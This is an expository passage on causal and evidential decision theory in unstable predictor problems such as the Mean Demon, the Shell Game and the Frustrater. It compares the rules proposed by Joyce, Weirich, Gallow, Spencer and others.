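When the agent cannot randomise, philosophers disagree about what the equilibrium implies she should do. Andy Egan revived this dispute in 2007 with a case called Murder Lesion. Mary, who is well trained in shooting, is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. But a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, so if she shoots, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. Egan argued that causal decision theory, applied to her initial beliefs, implies she should shoot, and that this is irrational.

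In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) assigns values to the outcomes in a version where Alfred is a despot: 10 for a hit, −30 for a miss and 0 for holding fire. The agent starts with a 20 per cent chance of having the lesion, so shooting has a U of 2. But Joyce thinks she should not act on this figure yet. A blackjack player who is allowed to look at her face-down card should do so before asking for another. Similarly, the agent should take account of her own preference for shooting, which is readily available evidence that she has the lesion. She has used all such evidence only when the lesion has a probability of 25 per cent, where shooting and holding fire are tied.

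In the Mean Demon, an evenly divided agent who calculates once finds that Act 1 is worth −25 and Act 2 is worth −50. On Joyce's view, she should not do Act 1 yet, because her preference for it is evidence about what the demon predicted. She should deliberate until the acts are tied, and may then do either.

In a 2008 article, Frank Arntzenius also held that a rational agent must be at the equilibrium when she decides. He treated being 2/3 confident of doing Act 1 as performing the corresponding mixed act. But he added that a person who can foresee regretting her decision has not decided rationally. Whichever act she does under the mean demon, she will wish she had done the other, and Arntzenius counts this against the act she finally does.

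Joyce replies that foreseen regret matters only if it changes the agent's present expected utilities. If an expert warns you that you will bitterly regret eating a very hot pepper, you should not eat it, because the warning is evidence about the pepper. In the unstable cases, the utilities at the equilibrium already include everything the agent can learn from her future regrets. With the mean demon's numbers, she has a 2/3 chance of doing Act 1 and finding that Act 2 would have been better by 50, and a 1/3 chance of doing Act 2 and finding that Act 1 would have been better by 100. Weighted by these chances, each regret comes to about 33, so they cancel out. Treating them as a separate objection to the acts would count them twice.

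Joyce adds that the agent need not fully trust the regrets she foresees, since she does not know which act would be the mistake. This is less comforting when the demon is infallible, because she is then certain that whichever act she chooses will be the mistake. Joyce likewise accepts that in Murder Lesion, shooting and holding fire are equally permissible at the equilibrium, even if shooters almost always miss, because people who hold fire almost always pass up a shot that would have hit.

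On Armendt's view, causal decision theory endorses whichever act has the highest U by the agent's current beliefs at every stage of her deliberation, so she need not reach the equilibrium. If she runs out of time while evenly divided, she should do Act 1. Skyrms similarly allows that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well do the one with the highest current U and put up with the regret. If the agent does reach the equilibrium, Armendt advises her to just pick. He thinks that Joyce and Arntzenius can accept this too, and that it spares her from working out the exact equilibrium in a complicated problem. But by Skyrms's argument about self-knowledge, she must not be able to foresee which act she will pick.

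According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both Arntzenius's and Joyce's solutions because they think deliberation should settle on an option. Schwarz has a related worry. He wants decision theory to work as instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover more than what the agent believes she will do.

The worry is more pressing for the Mean Demon than for the original Death in Damascus, where the man loses the same thing in either city. The agent will lose 100 if she picks Act 2 but only 50 if she picks Act 1. Joyce and Armendt still treat the two acts as equally good at the equilibrium, because the difference in losses reflects only what each act would indicate about the demon's prediction. Weirich, by contrast, holds that one of the two unratifiable options in his version of Death in Damascus is the rational choice.

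## The Shell Game, and rules for when ratifiability does not settle the choice

Neither demon leaves the agent with exactly one ratifiable act. The Shell Game does, but taking it looks like a mistake. Skyrms published the game in his book *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). A predictor foresees which of three options an agent will take, and she is certain that he is right. Weirich prints these payoffs:

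| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She takes B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| She takes C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If she supposes that she will take A, then A is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. If she supposes that she will take B, then B is worth 10 but C is worth 100. If she supposes that she will take C, then C is worth 20 but B is worth 200. A is therefore the only ratifiable option. Yet people who take A get 1, while those who take B get 10 and those who take C get 20.

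Deliberation leads the agent away from A unless she starts out almost certain that she will choose it. Skyrms has her start with a probability of 1/3 for each option, so that U is 1/3 for A, 70 for B and 40 for C. One round of the Darwin rule cuts the probability of A to 0.3 per cent. Her probabilities soon settle at 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, where each has a U of about 73. She is then torn between two unratifiable options, as she would be under the mean demon.

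Weirich holds that C is the rational choice. His agent already knows everything that reasoning alone can show her, so he regards any initial leaning towards A or B as irrational.

### Choosing among the ratifiable options

Harper's rule is to take the ratifiable option with the highest U. On Weirich's reading, the agent calculates U from her beliefs at the last moment of deliberation. If she has no chance device, the rule selects A in the Shell Game.

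She could also use a device to choose between B and C at even odds. This mixed strategy is ratifiable if, supposing she uses it, she is 2/3 confident that the predictor guessed B and 1/3 confident that it guessed C. B and C are then worth the same to her, and A is worth nothing. The device also has a higher U than A unless she is at least about 98 per cent sure that the predictor foresaw A, so Harper's rule normally recommends the device.

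Weirich has two objections. Under Harper's rule, an agent facing the nice demon who is nearly sure at the last moment that she will do Act 1 should do it, which gets her 1 instead of 2. Weirich argues that the utilities the rule uses are out of date by the time she decides, because they leave out what she learns from deciding.

He also objects that the rule depends on mixed strategies. Without them, it gives no answer in Death in Damascus and the wrong answer in the Shell Game. Harper considers such cases pathological and thinks a rule need not cover them. But a predictor can create such a case just by penalising randomising, and the agent must still choose what to do.

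Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), press the objection with a milder version of the game, which they also credit to Skyrms. One shell pays 1 if the predictor foresaw that choice and nothing otherwise. Each of the other two pays 9 if he foresaw it and 10 if he foresaw the other of the two. Only the shell that pays 1 is ratifiable, but an agent who takes one of the others gets 9 if the predictor is right, and could have got only 1 more by choosing differently. Spencer and Wells argue that putting ratifiable options first treats ratifiability as infinitely valuable, although it does not make an option any more worth choosing.

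### Opposed and unopposed options

Weirich bases his rule on two goals. One is to bring about the best consequences, given how things stood before the choice. The other is to have the best life overall, including earlier events that go with the choice, such as the prediction. He gives priority to the first goal, but he doesn't require an option to meet it when looking for something better would only lead the agent in a circle.

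The rule works as follows:

1. The agent can step from option X to option Y if Y is at least as good as X, supposing that she takes X: U(Y given X) ≥ U(X given X). A series of such steps is a path.
2. Y opposes X if Y is strictly better than X, supposing that she takes X, and no path leads from Y back to X.
3. She discards every option that some other option opposes.
4. From the rest, she takes the one with the highest U(X given X). When the predictor is certain to be right, this is what X pays if he foresaw it.

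Since U(X given X) equals V(X) in these cases, the last step amounts to applying evidential decision theory only to the options that have passed a causal test.

In a finite problem, at least one option always passes. Suppose that Y opposes X. Then no path leads from Y back to X. If X also opposed Y, X would be better than Y on the supposition of Y, and there would be such a path. So X does not oppose Y. Now suppose that Z opposes Y. Then no path leads from Z to Y. No path leads from Z to X either, because the step from X to Y would extend it to Y. So neither X nor Y opposes Z. In the same way, each further opponent must be a new option that none of the earlier ones oppose. The options eventually run out, and the last one reached has no opponent.

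Weirich applies the rule to the Nice Demon, Death in Damascus and the Shell Game, and the same steps settle the Mean Demon and Newcomb's problem.

- **Nice Demon.** Both acts are ratifiable, so neither has an opponent. Act 2 pays 2 when the demon foresees it and Act 1 pays 1, so she should do Act 2.
- **Mean Demon.** Each act leads to the other, so neither has an opponent. She should do Act 1, because losing 50 is better than losing 100.
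- **Shell Game.** A has no opponent because it is ratifiable. B and C lead to each other, so they have none either. She should take C, which pays 20 when the predictor foresees it.
- **Newcomb's problem.** Two-boxing is better on either supposition, so no path leads back from it to one-boxing. It therefore opposes one-boxing, and she should take both boxes.

The rule therefore accepts the causal answer to Newcomb's problem without requiring a ratifiable act in other problems. Its support in the Shell Game rests mostly on intuition, and Weirich reports that Eells in 1985 had the opposite intuition about a similar problem.

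The rule's last step also makes its recommendation depend on money that the agent cannot affect. Suppose the nice demon gives her an extra 10 whenever he has predicted Act 1, whichever act she then does. Both acts are still ratifiable, but Act 1 now pays 11 when he predicts it and Act 2 still pays 2 when he predicts that, so the rule switches to Act 1. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes because the million is already there or not there has the same reason to ignore the extra 10.

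### Degrees of ratifiability

A more recent proposal ignores such extras. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020), and David Barnett, in "Graded Ratifiability" (2022), compare how ratifiable the options are. In a choice between A and B, the score of A is

U(A given A) − U(B given A)

and the score of B is U(B given B) − U(A given B). The agent should prefer the option with the higher score. Under the nice demon, Act 1 scores 1 and Act 2 scores 2. Under the mean demon, Act 1 scores −50 and Act 2 scores −100. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores −1,000 and two-boxing scores 1,000. The extra 10 makes no difference, because it raises both terms in the score of Act 1 and cancels out.

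Gallow explains the subtraction by distinguishing two kinds of news an act can bring. An agent should ignore news about how much the world has already provided, but take into account news about how much the act will improve on that. Evidential decision theory counts both kinds, and causal decision theory counts neither.

With three options, this approach gives a different answer from Weirich's in the Shell Game. In pairwise comparisons, B beats A by 10 to 1, C beats A by 20 to 1, and B beats C by −90 to −180. So B beats both of the others, although C has a higher payoff when the predictor foresees it.

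Pairwise comparisons can also form a circle. In a three-box example from Gallow, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. On Barnett's theory, the agent should have these circular preferences. Gallow considers them irrational and says the agent should respond to the strongest comparisons first, dropping any that would complete a circle. Here the agent drops the preference for R over P and takes P.

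In 2023 Jack Spencer objected that graded ratifiability can forbid an agent from taking the option she knows is best. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* (2024), presents the objection using the nice demon's payoffs. Amelia's fairy godfather put $1 in envelope *a* if he predicted that she would take *a*, or $2 in envelope *b* if he predicted that she would take *b*. Amelia has resolved to take *a*, knows that she will, and knows that he predicted correctly, so she can work out that *a* holds $1 and *b* is empty. Graded ratifiability still requires her to take *b*. Spencer thinks it is undeniable that someone may choose an option if she knows that she will choose it and that it is the best one.

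Gallow replies that causal decision theory violates the same principle. Suppose the larger prize is now $1,000 and an agent called Casey is 99.9 per cent sure of taking the $1 envelope. U is 0.999 for that envelope and 1 for the other, so causal decision theory requires Casey to take the other. But if Casey's confidence amounts to knowledge, Casey knows the other envelope is empty. Gallow concludes that the principle is false, because knowledge leaves room for a small chance of error. For example, people sensibly buy insurance they know they won't need.

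The comparison with insurance fits Casey better than Amelia, because Casey's prize is large enough to make up for her tiny chance of winning it. If Amelia is 99.9 per cent sure that she will take *a*, then by her present beliefs, *b* is worth a fifth of a cent. Gallow's reply shows that causal decision theorists cannot consistently rely on Spencer's principle, but it does not make the advice to Amelia look less strange.

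### An unstable problem with a safe option

Spencer and Wells add a safe option to a problem like the mean demon's. An envelope holds $40, and two boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided the $100 according to the choice it foresaw:

| | It predicted box A | It predicted box B | It predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
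| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| She takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the U of the two boxes adds up to $100. At least one box therefore has a U of $50 or more, so the envelope never has the highest U. Deliberation does not change this, because leaning towards the envelope only makes the boxes look better. But people who take the envelope always get $40, while those who take a box nearly always get nothing.

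Spencer and Wells hold that she must take the envelope. In their view, a quantity can determine what is rational only if it can guide the agent, meaning that she can know what she will choose and that her choice maximises that quantity. U can guide her in Newcomb's problem, since she can expect to take both boxes and still see that taking both has the higher U. It cannot guide her in the Frustrater, because whichever option she expects to take, another has a higher U.

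They also reject the comparison with one-boxers, who get rich only because the predictor left them more money. In the Frustrater, the boxes hold $100 in total, whatever the prediction, so people who take a box cannot blame their poor results on having less money available.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, offers causal decision theorists a different explanation of the envelope's appeal. Solomon uses a theory of Lara Buchak's on which an agent may give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose that she squares those chances, and gives the envelope a probability of 1/2 and each box 1/4 of being the predicted choice. A box then has a 3/4 chance of paying at least $50 and a 1/4 chance of paying $100. Its ordinary U is $50, but its risk-weighted value is

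(3/4)² × 50 + (1/4)² × 50 = 31.25

which is less than $40. A causal decision theorist who thinks such caution rational can therefore take the envelope. One who thinks it irrational can dismiss the intuition about the envelope as the same mistake people make in other choices involving risk.

Solomon accepts that this does not make the envelope the only rational choice. If the agent becomes sure enough that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope, each box seems nearly certain to contain $50. An agent who squares her chances and treats the boxes alike would settle at a probability of about 77 per cent for the envelope, where all three options are tied.

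A variant in Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024) is a problem for both this explanation and graded ratifiability. It doubles the money in the boxes to $200 and leaves the envelope at $40. People who take a box still get nothing, so Borchert and Spencer think the case for the envelope is as strong as before. But for the agent who squares her chances, at least one box is now worth $50 or more whatever she believes. She would have to be more averse to risk to keep choosing the envelope, and even then a large enough sum in the boxes would tempt her to take one. The doubling also changes the verdict of graded ratifiability. When the envelope is compared with a box, the envelope scores −10 and the box −40 in the original problem, but the envelope scores −60 and the box −40 in the doubled version.

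Weirich's rule selects the envelope in both versions, because paths connect all three options and the envelope pays the most when the predictor foresees it. The rule does worse when Borchert and Spencer add the option of paying $20 for the envelope. A second predictor has put an extra $40 in the envelope and in each box if he foresaw that she would pay. If paying and taking the envelope for free were the only options, taking it for free would oppose paying, as two-boxing opposes one-boxing.

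When the boxes are available, however, there is an indirect path from taking the envelope for free back to paying for it. If she takes the envelope for free, she gets $40 but would have gotten $100 from a box. If she takes that box, she gets nothing but would have gotten $20 even by paying for the envelope. Paying therefore has no opponent, and it yields $60 when the predictors foresee it, more than any other option yields when foreseen. Under the rule, she should pay for an envelope she could have for free, only because there are also boxes that she should not take.

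### The price of stable advice

Evidential decision theory, Weirich's rule and graded ratifiability all give advice that does not depend on what the agent expects to do. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* (2024), Gallow proves that plausible theories of this kind must give up the sure-thing principle, which goes back to Leonard Savage. The principle says that if an agent cannot influence whether a proposition E is true, and two acts are equally rational if E is false, then she can rank the acts just as she would if E were true.

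A small change to the mean demon case shows the conflict. Suppose the demon pays 1 for whichever of two acts he did not predict, and nothing for the other. Suppose also that, whatever the agent does, the demon has a one-in-ten chance of being away. If he is away, Act 1 pays 1 and Act 2 pays nothing.

1. If the demon is there, the acts are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. If he is away, Act 1 is better. By the sure-thing principle, Act 1 is better overall.
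2. Supposing that she does Act 1, the expected payoffs are 0.1 for Act 1 and 0.9 for Act 2. Supposing that she does Act 2, they are 1 and 0.
3. The sure-thing principle also lets her subtract the same amount from both payoffs under one supposition, or divide both by the same positive number, without changing the ranking. This is because adding a possibility in which both acts pay the same would alter the payoffs in just this way, and the principle lets her ignore such possibilities.
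4. Subtracting 0.1 from both payoffs under Act 1 and dividing by 0.8 gives 0 and 1. These are the payoffs for the symmetrical case, in which the acts rank equally. So Act 1 is both better than Act 2 and no better.

The proof assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and that a theory never recommends an act whose every outcome is worse than every outcome of the alternatives. Evidential decision theory and Weirich's rule violate the principle at the subtraction step, which removes the advantage they give to Act 1. Graded ratifiability allows the subtraction step but not the division step.

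Gallow notes that the deliberators described by Skyrms and Joyce also violate the sure-thing principle, even though the advice they get can depend on their starting beliefs. In this example they would settle at a probability of 5/9 for Act 1, with the two acts tied. An agent who maximises U given her present beliefs satisfies the principle, but the advice she gets may change as soon as she starts to follow it. Gallow thinks a permission that disappears whenever someone uses it is not a real permission, and would rather give up the sure-thing principle.

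The table gives each rule's verdict when the predictor is certain to be right and the agent has no chance device.

| Rule | Nice Demon | Mean Demon | Shell Game | Newcomb's problem | Frustrater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest V | Act 2 | Act 1 | C | One box | Envelope |
| Highest U by present beliefs | Depends on beliefs | Depends on beliefs | Depends on beliefs | Both boxes | A box |
| Highest U among ratifiable options | Depends on beliefs | No answer | A | Both boxes | No answer |
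| Highest V among unopposed options | Act 2 | Act 1 | C | Both boxes | Envelope |
| Graded ratifiability | Act 2 | Act 1 | B | Both boxes | Envelope |
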